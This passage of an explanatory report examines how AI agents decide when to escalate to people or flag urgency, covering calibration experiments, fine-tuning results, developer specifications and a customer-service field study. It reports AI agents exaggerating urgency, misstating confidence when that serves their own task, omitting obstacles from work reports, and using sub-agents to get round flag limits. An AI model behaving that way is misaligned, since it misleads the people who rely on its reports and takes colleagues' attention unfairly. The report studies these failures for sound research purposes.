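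Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily. A team would therefore have to measure its own model's threshold, and measure it again after an update. The individual figures matter less, since all eight models are now fairly old.

The researchers also removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer how accurate it expected to be. In 201 of 304 comparisons, the model was overconfident. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an inferred expectation of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but a team that checked only the average would have missed errors in both directions. The model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on Wikipedia comments.

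This way of inferring confidence assumes that a model escalates only because it has low confidence in its answer. A side test on moral dilemmas gives some reason to question that, because the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time and the hints made little difference. An agent at work might likewise escalate anything that mentions a lawsuit, even when it has high confidence in its answer.

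### Teaching the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move two models toward the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, let them reason longer before answering, or did both. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the rule.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
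| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially only with both changes. With reasoning alone, the model predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted in too many doubtful cases. Even with both changes, it made the wrong choice about one time in five.

Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. For example, if the hint gives an accuracy of 91% and an error costs as much as four escalations, the expected cost of acting is 0.36 escalations, so the model should act. If an error costs as much as 20 escalations, the expected cost is 1.8, so it should escalate. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases with each of the three ways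 of describing the costs. It also chose correctly every time on the film task, which the researchers had left out of training.

However, the hints supplied the hardest part of the answer, the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed them, the share of correct choices on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because the right choice rarely depends on the exact figure when errors are weighted very heavily or very lightly. When an error counted as much as four escalations, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

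The training therefore taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. Agents at work seldom receive a reliable estimate of their chance of being right. A team could calculate one from its own records, such as the share of past password problems that the agent solved without help. But it would have no such records for new kinds of problems, which is where an agent most needs the estimate.

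### Costs that fall on other people

The experiment covers one agent and one person, so an escalation takes up only that person's time. In a shared channel, it also delays everyone whose requests it moves ahead of. Suppose an error costs $40 and an escalation takes $10 of an engineer's time. The agent should then escalate only when it is less than 75% confident that it is right. If the escalation also costs other senders $10 in delays, its full cost is $20 and the threshold falls to 50%. An agent that considers only the engineer's time will ask for help too often, even if it follows the rule perfectly and never lies.

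The right threshold changes with the length of the queue, as does the priority price discussed earlier. The agent may not need retraining each time, because the fine-tuned model handled six cost ratios, from 2 to 50, as long as the instructions stated them.

The models in the experiment also had nothing to gain by escalating. An agent that benefits from a person's help could understate its chance of being right, and one that benefits from finishing quickly could overstate it. Zhou and colleagues found that models changed their stated confidence when doing so won them a place, so a model that applies the threshold correctly in a neutral test may still misstate its confidence when the result affects its own task. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with a reward for getting help.

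### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 on how its Claude models should behave, lists false urgency as an example of manipulation. Companies that build products on Claude may not direct it to use false urgency to manipulate users against their interests. This rule protects users, but a colleague who receives an agent's "urgent" message is often a third party. The constitution's broader honesty standard covers everyone Claude deals with, so it would rule out a P0 label that Claude knows is false.

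OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, introduced a new version of the Model Spec that sets out five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. An agent that marked a routine request as critical would violate the value of honesty and probably that of care.

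The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which could lead agents to overstate urgency. An employee who asks an agent to get a laptop replaced today wants fast service. OpenAI (2025) addressed part of this conflict in the previous version by prohibiting models, by default, from misleading users, developers or third parties. Only an explicit instruction could override this default. An implied wish, such as "get this fixed today", would therefore not have authorized a false P0, though "file this as a P0" might have. OpenAI added that using its models to mislead others may violate its usage policies.

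Under the 2025 version, models were also supposed to prefer actions that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible, and it listed sending emails among the side effects to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice. However, users can now explicitly override the section on side effects, which used to be a fixed rule. Mowshowitz regretted this but noted an AI model's assessment that it changes little, given what users could already do.

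Under a new provision, models should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. If a company limited an agent to two flags a month, starting sub-agents to get more would seem to violate this provision.

These provisions give third parties some protection against deception and disruption, but they give little guidance on dividing scarce attention among honest requests. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes how the new version treats Slack messages and emails as a matter of privacy. In one example, the model must not reveal a user's pregnancy in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The example does not address how often an agent should interrupt those colleagues. The 2025 version told models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user, but that comparison leaves out other people waiting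 for the same engineer.

A company could fill the gap in its instructions to the agent by defining P0 with examples, as the University of Alaska Anchorage advises for people, and by telling the agent to consider delays to other senders. Written rules do not guarantee the behavior, though. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Whether the training carries over

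Priority signals take many forms, including ticket fields, pages and ordinary sentences. Training an agent on a few of these forms is useful only if it behaves the same way in the others. The fine-tuned model's success on the film task is weak evidence that it will, because that task had the same format as the training tasks.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

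This suggests that training on thousands of correctly labeled tickets may be a poor way to teach honesty about urgency. The agent could learn to fill in the priority field accurately and still falsely write "blocking the launch" in a chat. Training that explains why false urgency harms other people might generalize better, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test priority signals.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over to quite different situations, because Lindsey is describing the usual result across many efforts. A company should therefore not assume that a model trained to be honest will be honest about where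 its own work belongs in a queue.

Researchers could train one copy of a model on correctly labeled tickets and another on explanations of why accurate labels matter, then compare them on tasks that neither had seen, such as deciding whether to page an engineer at night. In some of the tasks, the agent should benefit from getting a quick response, because accurate reporting is of little use in a shared channel if it stops whenever exaggeration would help the agent.

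### Alarms that nobody sends

Too much training against exaggeration can also teach an agent not to bother people, so that it stays silent when it should speak up. This silence can do as much harm as a false alarm, or more.

Suppose that agents file the 100 daily requests in the earlier example. Three of the five urgent requests are obvious. The other two are among ten doubtful requests, each with a 20% chance of being urgent. If the agents flag all 13 obvious and doubtful requests, only 38% of the flags are correct, but the team has room for all of them and helps all five urgent senders promptly. If the agents flag only requests that are more likely than not to be urgent, every flag is correct. But the team then has 17 places left for the other 97 requests, so each of the two unflagged urgent requests has about an 18% chance of prompt help. On average, the team reaches only 67% of urgent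 requests in time.

With the earlier point values, the cautious flags produce about 50 points a day and the generous ones 65. But a developer who measured precision or counted interruptions would conclude that the cautious agents were better.

Feedback from users could push agents toward the same mistake. Someone woken at night by a false alarm can complain immediately, but someone who never hears about a problem can't complain until it causes damage, and may not connect the damage with the agent's silence. If developers train agents on these complaints, the training will penalize false alarms more reliably than unreported problems. This is the reverse of the uneven blame discussed earlier, which led to too many flags.

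*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The paper also reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

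The models may have omitted obstacles for reasons other than having learned to avoid bothering people. Leaving a fact out of a report is also different from failing to raise an alarm, but either way the person in charge does not learn that something needs attention. The improvement from added instructions is encouraging because a company can write such instructions without retraining the model.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also treated it as a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. It required a model that had broken its chain of command, the order of authority among its instructions, to stop and alert a person. But it warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could cause the approval fatigue described earlier. An agent can often report a problem without interrupting anyone, for instance by listing a missing file at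 the top of its summary and paging someone only if the file is needed that day.

Missed alarms are harder to audit than false ones because they leave no message to check. Agents in *CoworkerBench* could choose to do nothing and record why, and a team could require its own agents to record a reason whenever they choose not to act. A reviewer could then read a random sample of those reasons each week. Cases where an agent stayed silent because it had used up its signal budget should have their own label, because the remedy is a larger budget, not more training.

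### Escalations that come too late

The threshold rule also assumes the person who takes over gets the answer right. If that person succeeds with probability h, the expected loss from escalating is c + (1 − h)w, and the threshold becomes h − c/w. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold falls from 75% to 65% when the person succeeds 90% of the time.

A field experiment at the shopping company Alibaba suggests that when people take over chats from an AI agent, their success depends partly on the timing. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on the company's Taobao platform in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard problems, while still answering other chats themselves. Software monitored the agent's chats and escalated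 those that seemed likely to fail. Workers could also step in unprompted.

When the software escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the agent's ability, the worker's intervention preserved service quality. Intervention helped less when the software escalated because the customer was already frustrated. Workers sent fewer messages in those chats and did less to seek information and offer solutions. They sustained more effort when they had stepped in on their own before the customer became angry.

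Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not the reasons for escalation, so angry customers may have had harder problems. Pay could also have affected effort. Workers received a quality bonus for their own chats but only volume-based pay for chats the agent was eligible to handle. That might explain low effort in escalated chats generally, but not the difference between technical and emotional ones, since the pay was the same for both.

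If late escalations do get worse help, an agent that applies the rule only at the end may continue alone when it should have escalated earlier. Suppose a worker would succeed 90% of the time at the start of a chat but only 60% of the time once the customer is angry. The threshold for escalating then falls from 65% to 35%. An agent with a 50% chance of success should escalate at the start, but if it first applies the rule once the customer is angry, it will continue alone. Training should therefore teach an agent to consider escalation at set points, such as after its first failed attempt, and to take into account that help may be worth less later.

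Earlier escalation has a drawback too, because some of those chats would have gone well without help. Workers who supervised the agent gave their other chats more attention, switching away from them less often and for less time. Each unnecessary escalation would take some of that attention away from customers who had never dealt with the agent.
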